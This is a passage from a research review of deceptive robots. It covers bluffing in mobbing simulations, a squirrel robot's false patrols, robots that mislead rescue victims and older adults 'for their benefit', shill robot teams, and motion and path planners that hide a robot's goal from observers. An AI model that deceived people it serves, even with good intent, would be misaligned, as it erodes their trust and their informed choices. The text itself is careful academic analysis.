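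Whether bluffing helped depended on the size of the mob. Bluffing was the best strategy when the bluffers brought the mob up to the minimum size needed to drive the predator away, because then no bird was attacked. In smaller mobs, complete honesty gave the lowest death rate because the penalty for bluffing was high. When Davis and Arkin reduced that penalty, adding bluffers could lower the death rate even if the predator attacked.

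An invented example shows how all three results can arise. A predator flees from a mob of six or more. If the mob is smaller, it attacks one member at random, catching a strong bird 20% of the time and a weak one 80% of the time. Weak birds that stay out of the mob are safe. The group has four strong birds.

| Mob | Predator's response | Average deaths | Average risk per mob member |
|---|---|---|---|
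| 4 strong birds | attacks | 0.20 | 5.0% |
| 4 strong birds and 1 weak | attacks | 0.32 | 6.4% |
| 4 strong birds and 2 weak | flees | 0 | 0% |

Adding one bluffer increases the overall danger, but adding a second eliminates it. A weak bird should therefore join only if it expects another to join too. If it joins alone, it has a 16% chance of dying (one-fifth of 80%), while the risk to each strong bird falls from 5% to 4% because the predator has one more target.

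Bluffing is less dangerous if the predator catches a weak bird only 30% of the time. With one bluffer in the mob, the average number of deaths is then 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.22, and the average risk per member is 4.4%. That is lower than the 5% risk without the bluffer, even though the predator still attacks.

Unlike Wagner and Arkin's test for when to deceive, the mobbing model accounts for a signal's drawbacks and its chance of success. The evidence comes only from simulation, though Arkin wrote in 2012 that the team was beginning to transfer the model to robots. A real robot would have to estimate how large a mob it takes to make a particular enemy retreat. If its estimate were one too low, it might join a mob that was still too small and expose itself to attack.

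### Fixed triggers compared with a model of the mark

Wagner and Arkin's hider needs a detailed model of its partner, whereas the squirrel robot only has to recognise an orange ball, remember a list of empty sites and pick one at random. It can do this with a small processor and without knowing the competitor's preferences, which would be a considerable advantage against a stranger.

The squirrel robot still depends on knowledge of its competitor, but Shim and Arkin supplied that knowledge in advance. They wrote the competitor's program, so they knew that it looks for places where the squirrel robot lingers. To fool it, the squirrel robot has to wait at an empty site for longer than the competitor's threshold, a waiting time they set by trial and error. The false patrol might not work against a thief that searched for the food's scent or followed wheel tracks, and the robot cannot detect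 this or choose another signal. Wagner and Arkin's hider could at least switch from tracks to noise if it knew that the seeker was blind.

A fixed trigger can also produce the wrong behavior. If a friendly robot with an orange marking came to collect supplies, the squirrel robot would lead it to empty sites, even though their interests agree and the test for when to deceive would have returned "false". An enemy without the marking would see the honest patrol, because it would not trigger the deception.

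Real squirrels seem to rely on fixed rules for some decisions about storing food, and a rule that is right on average evidently serves them well enough. *Behavioral flexibility vs. rules of thumb* reports that theft is less likely farther from the cover of trees, and that grey squirrels go farther from cover to bury food than to forage. Yet they went no farther when potential thieves were present. Robin and Jacobs (2022), in *The socioeconomics of food hoarding in wild squirrels*, similarly describe wild grey squirrels in England as relying on prior rules of thumb rather than cues to the current risk.

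Squirrels also protect their food by spacing their nuts farther apart and turning their backs when others are near. After a theft, they may eat nuts on the spot or hide them in places that are harder to reach. Shim and Arkin note that squirrels move their remaining food after a theft, but their robot has no state for doing this, so it keeps using the same sites and the same false patrol after the competitor has found a store.

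A competitor that learned this pattern could use it to find the food. Suppose it knows all six sites in the simulation but not which three contain food. If it picks one at random, it has a 50% chance of finding food. If it has learned that the robot visits only empty sites when the robot knows it is being watched, it can rule out every site where it sees the robot stop. Its chance of finding food on the first try rises to 60% after it has seen the robot at one empty site, and to 75% after two. Once it has seen the robot at all three, it knows where the food is, just as it would if the robot had patrolled the sites with food.

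The robot could prevent this by visiting all six sites equally often, and waiting equally long at each, while the competitor is watching. Even an experienced competitor would then have only a 50% chance of choosing a real store. But a naive competitor that went to the first place where the robot waited would also find food half the time, whereas the original false patrol would always have sent it to an empty site. To choose between these two patrols, the robot would need at least a simple partner model that estimates how much the competitor has learned.

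Shim and Arkin tested only a competitor that followed a fixed rule, with a threshold they had set, and not one that learns. They also did not test a robot with a partner model guarding the same stores, which would have shown how much performance the simpler method sacrifices. Arkin acknowledged in *Robots that Need to Mislead* that sustaining a deception beyond a single encounter would require far more sophisticated models of the mark.

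Two competitors working together might not need to learn which sites are empty, because one could stay in view and keep the squirrel robot patrolling them while the other searched for the unattended stores. Shim and Arkin's algorithm handles only one deceiver and one competitor, and they left larger groups for future work.

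## Deceiving for the mark's benefit and deceiving in teams, 2013–2020

Wagner and Arkin's hider and the squirrel robot each tried to fool a single opponent for its own benefit. From 2013, Arkin's group at Georgia Tech also worked on robots that deceive people in order to help them, and later worked on teams of robots that mislead other robots. Neither project used the earlier test, under which a robot has a reason to deceive only if it depends on the mark and their interests conflict.

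### A taxonomy of robot deception

In *A Taxonomy of Robot Deception and its Benefits in HRI*, Shim and Arkin (2013) reviewed research on deception in psychology, biology and robotics and proposed a classification of deceptive robots. (HRI stands for human–robot interaction.) The taxonomy has three dimensions: whether the mark is a person or something else, such as an animal or another robot; whether the intended beneficiary is the robot or the mark; and whether the deception works through the robot's body, as camouflage does, or through its behaviour, which usually takes more computation. These make eight classes, and the table gives an example for five of them.

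| Mark | Beneficiary | Works through | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Robot | Body | A soft robot from Harvard that changes colour to match its surroundings |
| Person | Robot | Behaviour | A robot that suddenly acts against a person's expectations |
| Person | Mark | Behaviour | A therapy system that understates how hard a patient is pushing, so that the patient pushes harder |
| Robot | Robot | Behaviour | Wagner and Arkin's hide-and-seek robot |
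| Animal | Mark | Behaviour | A robot sheepdog |

The other three classes are easy to imagine. For example, a robot pet might comfort a patient with dementia who takes it for a live animal. The robot would be deceiving a person, through its body, for that person's benefit.

The sheepdog doesn't fit neatly into the taxonomy, which has no class for deception that benefits a third party, because herding mainly benefits the shepherd. Military robots present the same problem because their deceptions would serve the army that owns them.

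### Method, motive and opportunity

A robot that lies to help its mark cannot use the earlier test. If a rescue robot's only aim is the victim's welfare, its payoff equals the victim's in every cell of the outcome matrix, so correspondence is 1 and the test returns "false". In the matrix, a false signal can help only by changing what the mark does. But a comforting lie might help a trapped victim by reducing fear, even if the victim has nothing to decide.

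Shim and Arkin (2015) designed a model for such rescues. Victims' emotions can affect their safety, and rescuers often need their cooperation, so human rescuers sometimes conceal how serious an injury is. To work out when a robot should do the same, Shim and Arkin borrowed the ideas of method, motive and opportunity from criminology.

The method is the way the robot deceives. In 2014, Shim and Arkin developed an algorithm that generates false signals for the humanoid robot NAO. It starts from the true action, which combines a gesture, a facial expression and a distance from the person, and alters each part by omission or commission. Omission means leaving out the gesture or expression, or staying put when the robot should have moved. Commission means substituting something false, such as holding up two fingers instead of three or pointing at an orange instead of an apple.

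For emotional gestures, the algorithm uses a table of opposites. Suppose the true action is a fearful gesture with a negative expression at a distance of about a metre. The table pairs fear with anger, so the false gesture can be angry or neutral. The expression can be positive or neutral, and the distance can be any of three others, giving 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 combinations. A filter then removes the three that pair an angry gesture with a positive expression, leaving nine. Some of these would be unlikely to calm a person, because the algorithm does not predict how people will react.

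Motive concerns whether the situation justifies deceiving the victim, and opportunity concerns when to do it. Shim and Arkin handle both with case-based reasoning, in which a program reuses solutions to similar past problems. Each stored case contains a situation, an action and a rating from −3 to 3 of how much the action helps the victim. The robot goes through five steps:

1. It measures the victim's breathing, pulse and heart rate, judges the victim's emotion from speech, and checks the temperature and the air.
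2. It compares this situation with every stored case. Each feature gets a similarity score *k* between 0 and 1 and a weight *w* for its importance, and the overall similarity is the sum of all the *w* × *k* divided by the sum of the weights.
3. Among the most similar cases, it ignores those without a positive rating and picks one of the rest at random, favouring higher ratings. If none is positive, it moves on to less similar cases. If it runs out of cases, it takes the true action.
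4. It applies handwritten rules that adjust the chosen action to the current situation.
5. After it acts, a human expert rates the result, and the robot updates its memory.

The expected benefit to the mark thus replaces conflict. The robot can also choose to be honest, whereas Wagner and Arkin's procedure for choosing a signal considered only false ones. But the robot does not directly compare honesty with deception, so it may choose a lie rated 1 even if the truth would have been rated 3.

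The robot also learns poorly from failure. Suppose it tells a lie because a similar case is rated 2, and the expert rates the result −2. The robot stores the failure as a new case, but when the same situation arises again, it ignores that case because the rating is negative. It then finds the older case and may well repeat the lie.

### A frightened victim in a fire

In Shim and Arkin's worked example, a robot finds a frightened victim at the scene of a fire. The victim is breathing normally but has an abnormal pulse and heart rate, and the model treats the surroundings as safe. One stored case differs only in that the victim's pulse and heart rate are normal. Emotion and temperature have a weight of 2 and the other four features have a weight of 1, so the similarity is

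(1 + 0 + 0 + 2 + 2 + 1) / 8 = 0.75.

The stored action is deceptive and has a rating of 2, so the robot selects it. But one of the handwritten rules requires the true action whenever at least two of the three vital signs are abnormal, so the robot acts honestly.

The example is also an odd illustration of a comforting lie. The rescuers who inspired the model hide bad news, but here the surroundings are safe, so the true action is cheerful and the stored deception would hide that cheerfulness behind a neutral gesture and face. Shim and Arkin made up the cases and ratings to demonstrate the calculation, so the example is not evidence that the deception would help anyone.

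### A test with older adults

Shim and Arkin (2016) turned from rescue to rehabilitation in *Other-oriented Robot Deception* to test whether a robot's deception can benefit people. They recruited 34 older adults, with an average age of 69, who sorted pills into weekly organisers while listening to strings of letters. Ten times during the task, they heard a recorded prompt to give the third letter from the end of the string that had just stopped.

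A NAO robot responded to each answer with a happy or sad gesture. For half of the participants, these responses were always honest. For the others, the robot started responding happily to wrong answers once a participant had made several mistakes. It gave these participants about two false responses each, on average. All participants also did the task without the robot, with a screen that turned green or red instead.

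False encouragement did not improve performance. With the robot, the deceived participants gave 5.3 correct answers on average, compared with 6.6 for the others. Shim and Arkin report that this difference was not significant (*p* = 0.5), but that is inconsistent with their other figures. With about 17 people in each group, the difference would be significant whether the spreads they give are variances or standard deviations. If the mistake is in the *p*-value, the deceived participants did significantly worse.

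The deceived participants did report less frustration (*p* = 0.044), less time pressure (*p* = 0.009) and less effort (*p* = 0.006) on a standard workload questionnaire. The frustration result is weak because it would not remain significant after the usual corrections for comparing six ratings at once. It is also unclear whether lower effort is a benefit. Shim and Arkin suggest that the deceived participants were more engaged, but people who think they are doing well may try less hard. That would be a drawback in rehabilitation, where the therapy system in the taxonomy was meant to make patients work harder.

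This experiment tested false encouragement but not the model for choosing when to deceive, because the robot followed a fixed rule and had no stored cases to consult. The participants were undecided about such deception. They gave an average rating of 3.24, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), to the statement that a robot can hide or misrepresent information if this can help humans.

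### Pushing and pulling a team of robots

Arkin's group later returned to opponents with conflicting interests. Pettinati and Arkin (2019) studied how one team of robots could move another to a place where it would be at a disadvantage. They borrowed from con games the idea of a shill, an accomplice who poses as an ordinary player and wins so that onlookers will join in.

The simulation has three types of robot. The marks wander around a starting point. The shills wander among them, then head for a goal 200 metres away while sending out a signal that attracts the marks. A pushing robot follows the marks and drives them forward.

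A mark responds to the pushing or pulling only once it can see enough robots that are urging it to move or are already responding. Its threshold is either one or two robots. The rule comes from Granovetter's model of collective behaviour, in which people join a crowd once enough others have done so.

Each robot's movement is a weighted sum of several simple behaviours. Once a mark reaches its threshold, it is drawn to the nearest shill, moves away from the pushing robot, avoids collisions and wanders slightly at random. If *d* is the distance in metres to the shill or the pushing robot, the two main influences are

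pull = *d* / 10

push = (10 − *d*) / 10.

Both are zero beyond 10 metres. The pull on a mark 8 metres behind a shill is strong, at 0.8, but it disappears if the gap grows to 11 metres. This may explain why shills worked much better when another robot was pushing from behind.

Pettinati and Arkin ran 20 trials in each of 36 conditions, varying the number of each type of robot and the size of an obstacle in the middle of the course. For some of these conditions, the table gives the average share of marks that reached the goal within 2,000 steps.

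| Deceiving team | 4 marks, no obstacle | 4 marks, large obstacle | 12 marks, no obstacle | 12 marks, large obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing robot only | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 shill only | 21% | 10% | 8% | 6% |
| 3 shills only | 25% | 10% | 13% | 5% |
| Pushing robot and 1 shill | 100% | 79% | 46% | 42% |
| Pushing robot and 2 shills | 93% | 58% | 58% | 44% |

The pushing robot on its own split up the marks and got stuck between them. Adding a shill solved this for small groups, but no team delivered all 12 marks. A second shill made no significant difference to the share of marks delivered. It slowed successful trials with four marks and either no obstacle or a small one, because the group was less cohesive. Three short demonstrations with physical robots went much like the simulation.

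The combination moves robots better than either part alone, but it is unclear whether it deceives them. Pettinati and Arkin suggest that the shills' signal could falsely indicate safety or something of interest. In the simulation, however, the marks are simply programmed to follow the signal and have no beliefs that could be false. The pushing robot resembles earlier robots that herded ducks by acting as predators. Pettinati and Arkin describe that approach as using fear rather than deception, although the group's taxonomy of robot deception had included a robot sheepdog.

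### Shills that look like marks

*Wolves in Sheep's Clothing* (Pettinati, Arkin and Krishnan, 2020) came closer to a real con game by removing the pushing robot and making the shills indistinguishable from the marks. A leader drives to the goal, whose location only it knows. Each mark counts the robots it sees "moving with intent", meaning that they have travelled far enough in the last ten steps. When the count reaches the mark's threshold, it moves towards those robots. Shills are attracted to the leader as well as to the other fast-moving robots, so they add to the number that the marks see and help pull the group towards the leader.

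In one set of simulations, the 12 marks had thresholds from one to seven, with one mark at each extreme and two at each level in between. If every robot could see all the others, the leader alone would set off the mark with a threshold of one, those two would set off the two marks with a threshold of two, and the movement would spread to the whole group. But marks can see only nearby robots, so the spread can fail at the start if the mark with a threshold of one loses sight of the leader. A shill beside the leader makes the start more reliable, because the two together can set off any mark with a threshold of two.

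The simulations fit this explanation. In ten trials per condition with no obstacle, the median share of these marks that reached the goal was 0% with no shills, 42% with one and 100% with two. When all the marks had thresholds of one or two, the leader usually did well alone and shills made no significant difference.

At first, the shills were so strongly attracted to the other moving robots that the group often stopped just short of the goal. Shills helped only after the researchers reduced this attraction. Even then, a large obstacle brought the median down to 0% with any number of shills, because the shills often lost sight of the leader and did not know where the goal was.

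### Decisions left to the designers

The rescue model gives a robot a reason to deceive someone whose interests it shares, but people make most of the judgements. Experts provide the initial cases and ratings, the weights, and the rules for adjusting actions, and they also rate each result. The robot cannot independently tell whether a lie helped, and the victim does not help decide what counts as a benefit.

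The robots in the team simulations do not decide whether to deceive. The shills set off when the pushing robot or the leader does, even if the marks would have followed without them. The team could use a partner model that estimated the marks' thresholds to decide whether it needed shills and how many to send. Pettinati and colleagues suggest that shills could observe the marks' movements and coordinate their own movements, but point out that any extra behaviour would make them easier to tell apart from the marks.

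## Movements and routes that hide a robot's goal, from 2014

Wagner and Arkin's hider could choose from a short list of false signals, and the squirrel robot had only one. A robot reaching for an object or driving to a destination cannot avoid showing observers which way it is heading, but it can choose among countless paths to its goal, each of which gives a different impression. From 2014, researchers treated that choice as a planning problem. They gave the robot an observer model, an assumption about how someone watching infers its goal from its movements, and had it search for a path that would mislead such an observer.

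*An Analysis of Deceptive Robot Motion* (Dragan, Holladay and Srinivasa, 2014), from Carnegie Mellon University, introduced robot movements that hide the robot's goal. *Deceptive robot motion* (Dragan, Holladay and Srinivasa, 2015) expanded this work into seven studies with people, including one in which the robot deceived the same person repeatedly. Masters and Sardina later applied a similar idea to whole routes across a map and worked out how close a robot can get to its destination before an observer identifies where it is going.

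### How an observer infers a goal from movement

The observer in the model expects the robot to move efficiently. If a robot arm facing two bottles swings left, the observer concludes that it is reaching for the left bottle, because swinging left would be a wasteful way to reach the right one. The model uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability the observer gives each goal, based on how likely the goal seemed beforehand and how well it explains the movement.

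Let *S* be the robot's starting point, *Q* its current position and *C* the cost of its movement so far. Let cost(*Q*, *G*) be the lowest possible cost of getting from *Q* to a goal *G*. The observer's probability for *G* is then

*P*(*G* | movement so far) = (1/*Z*) × *P*(*G*) × exp(−*C* − cost(*Q*, *G*)) / exp(−cost(*S*, *G*)).

*P*(*G*) is the probability of the goal before the robot moved, and *Z* scales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. The top of the fraction contains the total cost of reaching *G* by way of *Q*, and the bottom contains the cost of the most efficient route. The bigger the detour would be for a goal, the less likely the observer thinks that goal is.

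The cost so far is the same for every goal, so it cancels out. What matters is the robot's progress towards each goal, which is cost(*S*, *G*) − cost(*Q*, *G*). With a real goal *R* and a decoy *D* that seemed equally likely at the start, the probability of *R* is

exp(progress towards *R*) / (exp(progress towards *R*) + exp(progress towards *D*)).

Suppose cost is distance in metres across an open floor. The decoy is 8 metres straight ahead of the start. The real goal is 6 metres to the left of the decoy, which puts it 10 metres from the start.

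| Robot's position | Progress towards *R* | Progress towards *D* | Observer's probability for *R* |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Halfway along the direct route to *R* | 5 | 3 | 88% |
| Halfway along the direct route to *D* | 2.8 | 4 | 23% |
| At *D* | 4 | 8 | 2% |
| 2 metres past *D*, on the way to *R* | 6 | 6 | 50% |
| 4 metres past *D*, on the way to *R* | 8 | 4 | 98% |

A robot that goes straight to *R* reveals its goal early, while one that goes by way of *D* keeps the observer wrong for most of the trip. The percentages depend on the unit of distance, however. If distances were in centimetres, the formula would make the observer almost certain at every position in the table where progress towards the two goals differs. The order of the goals would stay the same, so the model predicts which goal an observer favours more reliably than how strongly the observer favours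 it.

Dragan and colleagues used a cost function based on squared speed, which makes a straight line at constant speed the most efficient movement when nothing is in the way. This matched what people expected of a simple robot. When asked to draw how a dot on a screen would normally travel to a goal, every participant drew a straight line.

### Exaggerating, switching and ambiguous motion

To find out how people would deceive with movement alone, the researchers asked the same participants, six novices and a professional animator, to draw deceptive paths for the dot in 11 layouts. In the layouts with two goals, 67% of the novices' paths exaggerated the movement towards the wrong goal before turning to the right one. Another 14% switched back and forth between the goals, 5% stayed ambiguous for as long as possible, and 7% went to the wrong goal in the ordinary way and then moved on.

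The robot can generate versions of the three main strategies by optimising different quantities over the whole movement:

- **Exaggerating** maximises the observer's probability for the decoy.
- **Switching** maximises the probability of the decoy for the first quarter of the movement, the real goal for the second, the decoy again for the third and the real goal for the last.
- **Ambiguous** motion minimises the difference between the two goals' probabilities.

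In each case, the program starts with the direct path and repeatedly bends it in the way that most improves the chosen quantity, while keeping it smooth and clear of obstacles. An exaggerating robot may swing out beyond the straight line to the decoy, since moving further from the real goal makes that goal an even worse explanation for its movement. Planning took less than a second for a robot arm with seven joints.

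The preference for smooth paths excludes some good tricks, such as an animator's path with turns too sharp for the optimiser to produce. The animator's dot first moved sideways to line up with the decoy, then headed straight for it and turned away just before arriving.

According to the model, exaggerated motion should deceive best because it makes the observer confident in the wrong goal. Ambiguous motion can at best make the goals seem equally likely, and switching motion points to the real goal half the time.

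### Whether people were fooled

Dragan and colleagues tested these predictions with online viewers, each of whom watched one clip of an unfinished movement and guessed where it was going. In the first test, with 234 viewers, the model's exaggerated path, the animator's path and a typical novice's path all fooled significantly more people than a straight line did. The model's path was nearly as deceptive as the animator's, but it revealed the real goal sooner. Near the end, 65% of viewers identified that goal, and the path was no longer significantly better than the straight line. The novice's path worked best at that stage because the dot circled the decoy, which viewers described as hovering, but nothing in the model would lead a robot to discover this tactic.

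A second test, with 313 viewers, compared the three strategies. Exaggeration fooled the most people, followed by ambiguous motion and then switching, and all the differences were significant. Ambiguous motion did better than the model predicted because many viewers were sure the dot was "clearly" heading for one goal while it moved straight up the middle.

The method also worked for the robot arm. Among 120 online participants, its exaggerated reach towards the wrong bottle fooled significantly more people than a direct reach. Some who saw the arm turn back towards its real target still believed it was reaching for the other bottle, explaining the turn, for example, as an adjustment to get the correct angle. When six people tried to deceive with their own arms, three moved much as the robot had. Another avoided exaggeration because they thought it would make an opponent suspicious.

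Twelve people played a game with the robot itself, in which they tried to grab the bottle it was reaching for. The robot moved directly in two practice rounds and deceptively in the third. Seven players thought that the robot had deceived them intentionally. Of the other five, two attributed the deception to a programmer and three assumed that the arm had to move that way. Ratings of the robot as an adversary rose significantly, and trust in it fell significantly. But no comparison group played a third round without deception, so some of the change might have come from playing again. The discussion also lists perceived intelligence among the significant increases, but that increase was not significant (*p* = 0.11).

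The last study tested repeated deception. Fifty-one people watched the dot in six rounds, guessed its goal halfway through each one and then saw where it ended up. In the first round, exaggeration fooled everyone, while ambiguous motion fooled about 40%. By the sixth round, ambiguous motion was significantly more effective. When there are two goals, a robot that always starts toward the wrong one reveals the right one, just as Wagner and Arkin's hider would reveal its location to a seeker that knew the hider always lied.

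A robot can prevent this by exaggerating half the time and moving honestly the rest, so its apparent goal carries no information. Dragan and colleagues tested a strategy that exaggerated in the first round and chose at random after that, and it fooled people more often overall than either alternative. This was partly because the random choices happened to leave the robot deceiving in four of the six rounds, so anyone who trusted it throughout would have been wrong two-thirds of the time.

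### Routes that show a false goal or hide the real one

A robot crossing a city or a building has to plan around walls and roads, and its observer may need to act before it arrives. In *Deceptive Path-Planning*, Masters and Sardina (2017) give the example of a convoy taking an important person to one of five destinations while an enemy waits to send an assassin as soon as the destination is clear. The map is a network of places joined by weighted links, and the planner has to find a route to the real destination that leaves the enemy unsure where the convoy is going.

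They took the enemy's reasoning from research on goal recognition, which tries to infer what an agent wants from its actions. In their version, the observer calculates a cost difference for every possible goal:

cost difference for *G* = cost(*n*, *G*) − cost(*S*, *G*),

where *n* is the robot's current location. The goal with the lowest cost difference is the most likely. This is the progress measure from the earlier table with its sign reversed, so the two models rank equally likely goals in the same order if they use the same costs. The ranking at any location is the same however the robot got there. A planner can therefore mark in advance which goal looks most likely at every point on the map.

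Masters and Sardina call a step truthful if the real goal is more likely than every other goal, and deceptive otherwise. They adopted two terms from general theories of deception. Simulation, or showing a false goal, occurs when another goal is strictly more likely than the real one. Dissimulation, or hiding the real goal, requires only that another goal is at least as likely. Simulation is therefore always dissimulation too, but a tie is only dissimulation. In the example above, the robot is simulating at the decoy but merely dissimulating 2 metres past it.

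The last deceptive point is the last place on a route at which the real goal is not yet the most likely. After it, the observer favours the real goal for the rest of the trip. Masters and Sardina measure how late this point comes by the distance left to the real goal along the optimal route. They don't count the steps taken to reach the point, because a robot could add steps by driving in circles.

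### How close the robot can get before the observer knows

The robot wants its last deceptive point to be as near to the real goal as possible. To find that distance, consider an optimal path from the decoy *D* to the real goal *R*. Somewhere along it is a tipping point where the two goals are equally likely. Let *b* be the cost of getting from this point to *R*. If costs are the same in both directions, the cost of getting from it to *D* is cost(*R*, *D*) − *b*. The two cost differences are equal at the tipping point, so

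*b* − cost(*S*, *R*) = cost(*R*, *D*) − *b* − cost(*S*, *D*)

2*b* = cost(*R*, *D*) + cost(*S*, *R*) − cost(*S*, *D*)

*b* = (cost(*R*, *D*) + cost(*S*, *R*) − cost(*S*, *D*)) / 2.

In the example, the three costs are 6, 10 and 8, so *b* = (6 + 10 − 8) / 2 = 4. As a check, the cost difference at that point is −6 for both the real goal (4 − 10) and the decoy (2 − 8).

The decoy cannot mask the real goal at any closer point, even one off the path between them. Suppose that *D* is at least as likely as *R* at some location *n*. Then

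cost(*n*, *R*) − cost(*S*, *R*) ≥ cost(*n*, *D*) − cost(*S*, *D*).

A path from *R* to *D* through *n* cannot have a lower cost than the optimal path, so cost(*n*, *D*) is at least cost(*R*, *D*) − cost(*n*, *R*). Substituting this into the first inequality gives cost(*n*, *R*) ≥ *b*. If there are several possible decoys, the planner calculates *b* for each and uses the decoy with the smallest *b*. A map may have no location at exactly that distance, in which case the robot must use a point slightly further out.

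The formula also implies that a convoy would do better with a decoy beyond its destination than with one on the way. If the real goal lies on the shortest route to the decoy, *b* is 0, and the robot can drive straight to its goal without giving itself away until it stops. If the decoy lies on the shortest route to the real goal, *b* is the whole distance between them, so the deception ends as soon as the robot passes the decoy.

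### Four strategies on game maps

Masters and Sardina compared four ways of planning a route, three of which aim for the tipping point:

1. Take the shortest route to the decoy, then go to the real goal.
2. Take the shortest route to the tipping point, then go to the real goal.
3. Do the same, but lean towards the decoy wherever there is a choice.
4. Take the cheapest route to the tipping point that avoids every truthful location, then go to the real goal.

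On the example's open floor, the direct route is 10 metres long, the first route is 14 metres and the second is 12.2 metres. The second route is also deceptive all the way to the tipping point, but where walls force detours, it may pass through places where the real goal looks most likely.

The researchers tested the strategies on 50 problems set on two video-game maps, adding three goals at random locations to each. They cut off each route at the distance from the goal where deception becomes impossible, then checked whether it was deceptive at various fractions of the remaining length. The table gives the share of routes that were deceptive at four of these points.

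| Route | Average cost | At 10% | At 50% | At 90% | At 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest route to the real goal | 215.9 | 78% | 40% | 22% | 12% |
| 1. Via the decoy | 375.2 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2. Via the tipping point | 245.2 | 92% | 76% | 62% | 74% |
| 3. Leaning towards the decoy | 245.6 | 90% | 72% | 68% | 70% |
| 4. Avoiding truthful locations | 248.7 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

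The fourth strategy was as deceptive as driving to the decoy, but its route was only 15% longer than the shortest one, compared with 74% for the decoy route. Leaning towards the decoy was not clearly better than the plain second strategy. Even the shortest routes were often deceptive at first, because a robot that has barely left its starting point could be going to several places.

The fourth strategy took at least 700 times as long to compute as the other deceptive strategies, mainly because the program worked out the probabilities as it searched. Preparing the map of probabilities in advance would remove most of that delay for a robot that often works in the same area.

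Its perfect score is less impressive than it looks, because the planner used an observer model to avoid truthful locations, and the same kind of model was then used to score the routes. No people took part. Masters and Sardina note that a person who sees the robot reach the decoy and keep going would immediately rule the decoy out, whereas the model remains deceived until the tipping point. In the example, the model gives the real goal a probability of only 2% as the robot reaches the decoy. They also acknowledge that their observer model does not account for deception, an assumption they consider reasonable for a first encounter.

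### Observers that expect deception

Rostobaya, Berneburg and colleagues (2025) dropped that assumption in *Deceptive Path Planning*. In their game, an attacker travels across a map to one of two goals, and only the attacker knows which. After every move, a defender has to commit new resources to one goal and cannot move them later. The attacker wants as few resources as possible at its real goal. A detour may mislead the defender, but it also gives the defender more time to build up defences, a drawback that the earlier objectives did not include.

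The defender can protect itself with a simple rule. Call the goal that seemed more likely at the start the favourite. After each move, the defender chooses the favourite with probability

(new progress towards the favourite) / (length of the move),

where new progress means how much closer the attacker has come than ever before. For example, if a 2-metre move brings it 1.5 metres closer than before, the favourite gets the resources with a probability of 75%. Over a complete route to the favourite, the expected resources there add up to the attacker's original distance from it, whatever detours it makes along the way. An attacker that is really heading for the favourite therefore gains nothing by deceiving this defender.

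An attacker heading for the other goal can still gain by starting along a route that also makes sense for the favourite. This works only if an attacker heading for the favourite sometimes takes the same route. Suppose the favourite has a probability of 60%, and an attacker going there leaves the shared route early one time in three. The chance that an attacker is heading for the favourite and still on the shared route is then 0.6 × 2/3 = 0.4, the same as the chance that it is heading for the other goal. While the attacker stays on the shared route, the defender can only guess its goal, even knowing the whole strategy. The two sides' strategies form an equilibrium.

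On one 10 × 10 grid, the equilibrium defender placed an average of 11.4 units at the real goal. A second defender, which used the observer model of Dragan and colleagues and always defended the goal it thought more likely, placed an average of 11.0 there against the same attacker. The gap is small, but the attacker was not trying to exploit the second defender, so the result probably understates the risk of trusting observed movements.

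Rostobaya and colleagues then tested the attacker's options on larger random maps, 200 for each obstacle density. Against the equilibrium defender, the equilibrium strategy did best, followed by ambiguous routes and then exaggerating ones. Exaggeration had fooled viewers most easily when they saw a single movement, so the ranking reverses when the observer expects deception. Viewers in the six-round study had shifted the same way with experience. The solution covers only maps with two goals and requires both sides to agree on each goal's initial probability.

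In *Value of Information-based Deceptive Path Planning Under Adversarial Interventions* (Suttle, Milzman and colleagues, 2025), the observer can also remove or slow parts of the map, and it picks the change it expects to hinder the robot most. The robot therefore looks for routes that reveal little that would help the observer choose. For example, if closing a particular bridge is the observer's best move whichever goal is real, the robot loses nothing by revealing its goal. In simulated grids, this method produced more efficient trips than planners designed for passive observers or a cautious planner that prepared for the worst closure, provided that the closure came during the period when deception mattered most. The observer still assumes that the robot travels fairly efficiently, so it does not suspect a trick.

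### Observers that see only part of the route

In the planners described so far, the observer sees every movement. In *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories*, Yammanuru, Lusardi and colleagues (2026) planned for several observers, some friendly and some hostile, who each see one region. The robot should reveal its goal to the friendly observers and hide it from the hostile ones. Their main measure, legibility, is the average probability that an observer assigns to the real goal while the robot is in view, with earlier moments counting for more.

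With one hostile observer, a straight path had a legibility of 0.440. Heading for a decoy in full view reduced this to 0.266, and going around the observer's field of view reduced it to 0. When a friendly and a hostile observer stood near the goals with partly overlapping views, the robot could stay in the friendly observer's view and out of the hostile observer's. Its legibility was then 0.540 to the friendly observer and 0 to the hostile one, compared with 0.438 to both on a straight path.

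Hiding therefore beat misleading on this measure, but the score of 0 is a convention used when the observer never sees the robot. Such an observer could still guess the goal correctly. *Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability* (2025) describes another way that unseen movements can reveal information. An observer who sees the robot somewhere it could have reached only through certain doors can infer that those doors are open without having seen them.

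Hiding a robot's goal from an enemy while showing it to a friend is much harder when both see the same movements. In one test, the enemy's region lay entirely inside the friend's, and the friend had a quarter of the enemy's weight. The planned path reduced legibility for the enemy from 0.431 to 0.368, but also reduced it for the friend from 0.442 to 0.369. In the opposite test, the friend had four times the enemy's weight, yet the planned path still veered towards a decoy. The objective set by Yammanuru and colleagues adds the friend's legibility to a quarter of the enemy's uncertainty. On that measure the path scored 0.54, worse than a straight line, which scored 0.57. Their optimiser uses a slightly different quantity from this objective and does not always find the best path.

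### Planners that learn or replan on the way

Planning a complete route in advance becomes a problem if a road closes or the destination changes. In *Deceptive Path Planning via Reinforcement Learning with Graph Neural Networks*, Fatemi, Suttle and Sadler (2024) trained a planner by trial and error, rewarding it for deceptive routes. The planner uses a graph neural network, which processes data as linked points, and its input covers only the robot's surroundings, not the whole map. They designed it to work on maps it wasn't trained on and to let an operator adjust the level of deception during a trip.

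Fang, Sadler and Blum (2026), in *Receding Horizon Multi-Agent Deceptive Path Planner*, achieved similar flexibility without training. Their robot lists the short paths it could take next and gives each a score, where lower is better, that combines distance from the real goal, deceptiveness and any extra requirements, such as a time limit. It then picks a path at random, with probability proportional to exp(−*λ* × score), follows some or all of it, and repeats the process. A higher *λ* makes the choice less random. If two paths score 1 and 2, the robot picks the first 73% of the time when *λ* is 1 and 95% when *λ* is 3. The designer decides how much weight deception gets, unlike in planners that come to deceive without being told to.

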